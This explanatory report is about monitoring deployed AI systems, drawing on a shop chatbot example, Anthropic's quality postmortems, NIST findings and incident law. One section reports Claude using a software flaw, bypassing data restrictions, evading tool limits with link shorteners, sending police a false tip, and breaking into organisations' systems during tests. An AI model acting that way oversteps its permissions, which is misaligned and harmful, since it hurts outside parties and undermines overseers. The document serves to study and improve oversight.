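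About 400 conversations a week concern gifts, so an error rate of 5 per cent means about 20 wrong answers a week. That estimate is based on one wording of the question, and the shop can get a better estimate from its log. Searching past replies for "60 days" finds the error whether the customer wrote "gift" or "present", but misses replies that promised two months. So the shop also uses its judge model to check every conversation about gifts. The model finds about 60 false promises, all from the past three weeks.

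The shop should start limiting the harm before it knows the cause. Within minutes it can pass gift questions to an employee, or answer them with a fixed reply that links to the policy page. It can then write to the 60 customers and decide whether to honour what the chatbot told them. Some organisations would find it harder to do without their system. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that hospital staff can lose skills they have handed over to a model, which makes the model difficult to switch off. They suggest that staff regularly practise important tasks without the model.

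If a fault began with a recent change, the quickest repair is usually to undo that change, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. That won't work if the old version has the same fault or the model's provider has withdrawn it. Undoing a change also brings back whatever problems the change had fixed. In this case, the shop had shortened the chatbot's instructions three weeks earlier and dropped a line that forbade exceptions to the returns policy. The shop restores that line and keeps the rest of the change.

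The shop adds the question to its regression tests and keeps monitoring real conversations about gifts. If the next 400 contain no false policy, the error rate is probably below 0.75 per cent, down from 5 per cent.

An organization can respond to a fault faster if it has already decided who may switch the chatbot off, including outside working hours. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report for NIST complained that it was unclear what to do once a monitor detected an anomaly.

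### From monitoring to exploration and back

The testers base a new charter on the gift error: "Find other cases where the chatbot invents an exception to a policy." One tester tries wedding lists, company orders and engraved items, and discovers a fault that no customer has complained about. The chatbot sometimes offers refunds on engraved items, which the shop never takes back.

The tester can't tell how often this happens, but the shop can find out by searching its log. If the past three months contain two such promises, the repair can wait for the next release, but if they contain 200, the shop should block the topic that afternoon. Either way, the shop adds invented exceptions to the list of faults that its judge must report, so that they are counted, unlike the faulty orders at the coffee company.

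### Faults in Claude that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

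The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to what looked like an ordinary change. It corrected the routing on 4 September.

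About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people when each person sends a lot of them. If 1 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 40 would have a one in three chance of being affected. In practice the fault was less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

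The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change responsible on 2 September. The third fault came from an attempt to improve how the software picks each word. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a worse fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. Whether this fault occurred depended partly on which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

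Anthropic undid this third change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, fitted the same fault, and undid the change there on 12 September. If it had checked every model that shared the code when it undid the change for Haiku 3.5, it might have spared Opus 3's users eight days of the fault. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

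Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial trials of changes on small groups missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely moved. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the replies people were complaining about.

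Grading a random sample of replies would not have caught the first fault quickly either. Even if half of the misrouted requests got a noticeably worse answer, the failure rate would have risen by only 0.4 percentage points, a change that would typically take months to show up on the shop's daily chart. Counting the short requests that reached the servers for long inputs would have revealed the problem without grading any replies. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints without reducing privacy.

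Six months later, something similar happened to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more changes that made answers worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.
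- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between actions to 25. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

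The deletion bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid it from the engineers at first. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version customers get, and that it will release risky changes gradually. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, but Opus 4.6 did not.

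LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain what had happened, while users assumed the problem was their own. Calling the whole decline silent is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product. But the article is right that a detailed explanation afterwards doesn't help someone deciding today whether to trust the tool. A short notice that answers may be worse than usual, even before the cause is known, would at least stop users from looking for a fault in their own work.

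### Actions on real websites

Other faults were found much more slowly because no user was there to report them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing data restrictions, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. These cases occurred during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, not in customers' use of a product. Anthropic considers their impact minimal.

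In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, though the site gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

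Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, although a note on Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police department had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter therefore limited the harm well before Anthropic discovered the tip.

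Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked all of the described cases in testing. This is a sensible regression test, but it can't show how well the tool would handle new kinds of action.

An earlier series of incidents shows that a fault can be hard to find even in complete records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into another company's systems during testing. The review found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

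Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this review had missed some of the transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as web addresses selected 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then read. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

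The result is reassuring, but finding four out of four incidents is limited evidence of the search's sensitivity. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The result also doesn't rule out milder faults, such as the police tip, which Anthropic discovered later that month.

### Does monitoring make systems more reliable?

The table summarizes these cases. For the last two, it gives the time until Anthropic found the incident, because there was no product to repair.

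| Fault | Began | What led to its discovery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Complaints | 30 days |
| Foreign characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | Complaints | 8 days |
| Faulty choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Complaints | Up to 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints | 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Complaints | 15 days |
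| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests, prompted by complaints | 4 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Not stated in the published accounts | 72 days |
| Break-in during a test | January 2026 | Preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator | About 7 months |

The cases in the table are weak evidence against monitoring. Companies write postmortems about faults that got past their checks, but they have little reason to publish an account when a monitor catches a bad change within an hour and an engineer undoes it, so the table leaves out such successes. The checks that failed were also mostly fixed tests, rather than people or judge models grading a random sample of real replies. The cases do support keeping an easy route for complaints, even though complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails.

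Recording everything isn't enough. Anthropic had the transcript of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone looked at it with the right question in mind.

None of these accounts compares monitored systems with unmonitored ones. Rao and colleagues set out to document the difficulties of monitoring, and Kellogg and colleagues describe a proposal rather than a trial. A company that supplies the same chatbot to 60 shops could test directly whether monitoring improves reliability by switching it on at 30 of them, chosen at random, and having people grade the same number of conversations from each shop six months later. It would have to use those grades rather than the shops' own records, because a shop that looks for errors will record more of them even if its chatbot makes fewer.

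A single operator can test how well its monitoring works by planting faults. For example, someone outside the monitoring team could slip 20 altered conversations a week into the set that the judge grades, without any customer seeing them, and record how many the monitor catches and how long the team takes to respond. This doesn't show whether the chatbot improves, which depends on what the team does about the faults.

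### What gets in the way

For their report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included about 200 experts from companies and universities and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job |
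| Operational | Whether the servers and other parts run steadily |
| Human factors | How people use the system and what they understand of it |
| Security | Whether it is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people |

The shop's search for policy errors is functionality monitoring, whereas counting misrouted requests would be operational monitoring. An operator who watches only one category can easily miss the cause of a fault that shows up in another. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which had more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting how people and AI systems affect each other.

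The lack of ground truth is perhaps the most basic barrier to monitoring, because in live use the right answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Monitoring is also expensive, especially when people must check outputs or an AI agent works through long tasks, and qualified staff are hard to hire. It also conflicts with privacy, which kept Anthropic's engineers from reading conversations they needed.

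Incentives make these problems worse. Participants said that developers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that competition rewards speed. Companies also gain little by reporting their own incidents and may expose themselves to lawsuits. These are practitioners' opinions, so they are a good guide to the kinds of obstacle that exist but not to how common each one is. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, still lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks among the open questions.

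### Who can see what?

Poor sharing of information matters so much because nobody sees the whole system. For the shop, which rents its model, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Model's developer | Shop | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's conversations | Some or none, depending on contracts and privacy rules | All | Those that customers share |
| Changes to the model | All | Those that the developer announces | Those that the developer announces |
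| The shop's correct policy | Only from public pages | Yes | Only from public pages |
| The same fault in other companies' products | Sometimes | Rarely | From news reports and databases |

If a developer updates a model and it starts inventing more exceptions to a shop's policies, the developer doesn't know about these false promises, and the shop that sees them may not know about the update. Each could find the cause much sooner with the other's information, but the shop's logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent. Even inside one company, managers may not know which AI systems employees use, particularly on personal accounts.

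Outsiders see the least, but they have fewer reasons to keep quiet about faults. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed Anthropic's decision to disclose its October cases but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification. Anthropic had found the January break-in because it was preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator.

### Pooling weak signals in hospitals

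A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks but check too few outputs from each to reveal a change. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping the tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and monitoring each group together. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes of doctors' visits and write instructions for patients going home. All three tasks involve summarising, and staff occasionally notice missing information in each. The hospital discovers only after combining the reports that the omissions occur with very long inputs. It then shortens the inputs for all three tasks.

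Pooling results across tasks can make a rise in errors easier to detect. In an invented example, the hospital checks 300 summaries a month for each of three tasks, and 2 per cent normally leave something out. It therefore expects six omissions per task, but one month it finds ten in each. A single task would have ten or more about 8 per cent of the time by chance, so that count alone is little cause for alarm. Across all three tasks, the hospital expects 18 omissions and finds 30. A total that high would occur by chance only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

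Pooling works less well if only one task has got worse, because the other two dilute the change. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need separate monitoring and human oversight. They also want hospitals to name in advance who must find the cause of a decline, since detecting a decline does not fix it. They recommend checking related models when one shows a weakness, because a supplier may update a model without the hospital knowing.

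Hospitals that use the same model could also pool their findings. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals could do this without sharing patients' data, as long as they log their use of AI in a standard way. The obstacles Rao and colleagues describe would still apply, since a hospital that reports many errors may just be the one that looks hardest for them.

### Incident databases

The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each run a public database of reported harms from AI systems. These databases can alert testers to kinds of failure that have already happened elsewhere. The false police tip, for instance, is a good reason for anyone with a web-browsing agent to test what it does with forms.

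The databases can't show how often AI systems fail. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that each database uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and participants said that the reports depend heavily on news coverage. The databases also don't record how often the same systems worked properly, so a rise in incidents could reflect a higher failure rate, more use or more news coverage. Some harms are never recorded as incidents. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly worse advice, it's possible that none of them will notice and report it. The shop's false gift policy misled 60 customers, but it would almost certainly never reach a database.

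### What the law requires

The strictest duties apply to uses that lawmakers consider risky. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. The organisation that uses the system must also monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. These include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report such an incident to the authorities, and less if someone has died.

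The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in the current text may differ. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. The shop's chatbot isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the shop to measure the chatbot's errors.

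Older rules for medical devices also cover software. In the EU, manufacturers must monitor a device's performance after it goes on sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. In the United States, they must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days. Whether these rules apply depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. A program that helps diagnose patients generally counts as a device, but one that only drafts notes for a doctor to correct may not.

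California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But they apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and they define these incidents narrowly. California's list covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

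An invented refund policy falls far short of that, as does a month of worse answers from Claude. Even the false police tip would probably fall outside California's definition, since nobody was hurt and Claude wasn't trying to deceive Anthropic. A customer who loses money through a chatbot's mistake has to rely on ordinary consumer and contract law. That may make the shop pay, but it doesn't require the shop to look for further errors.
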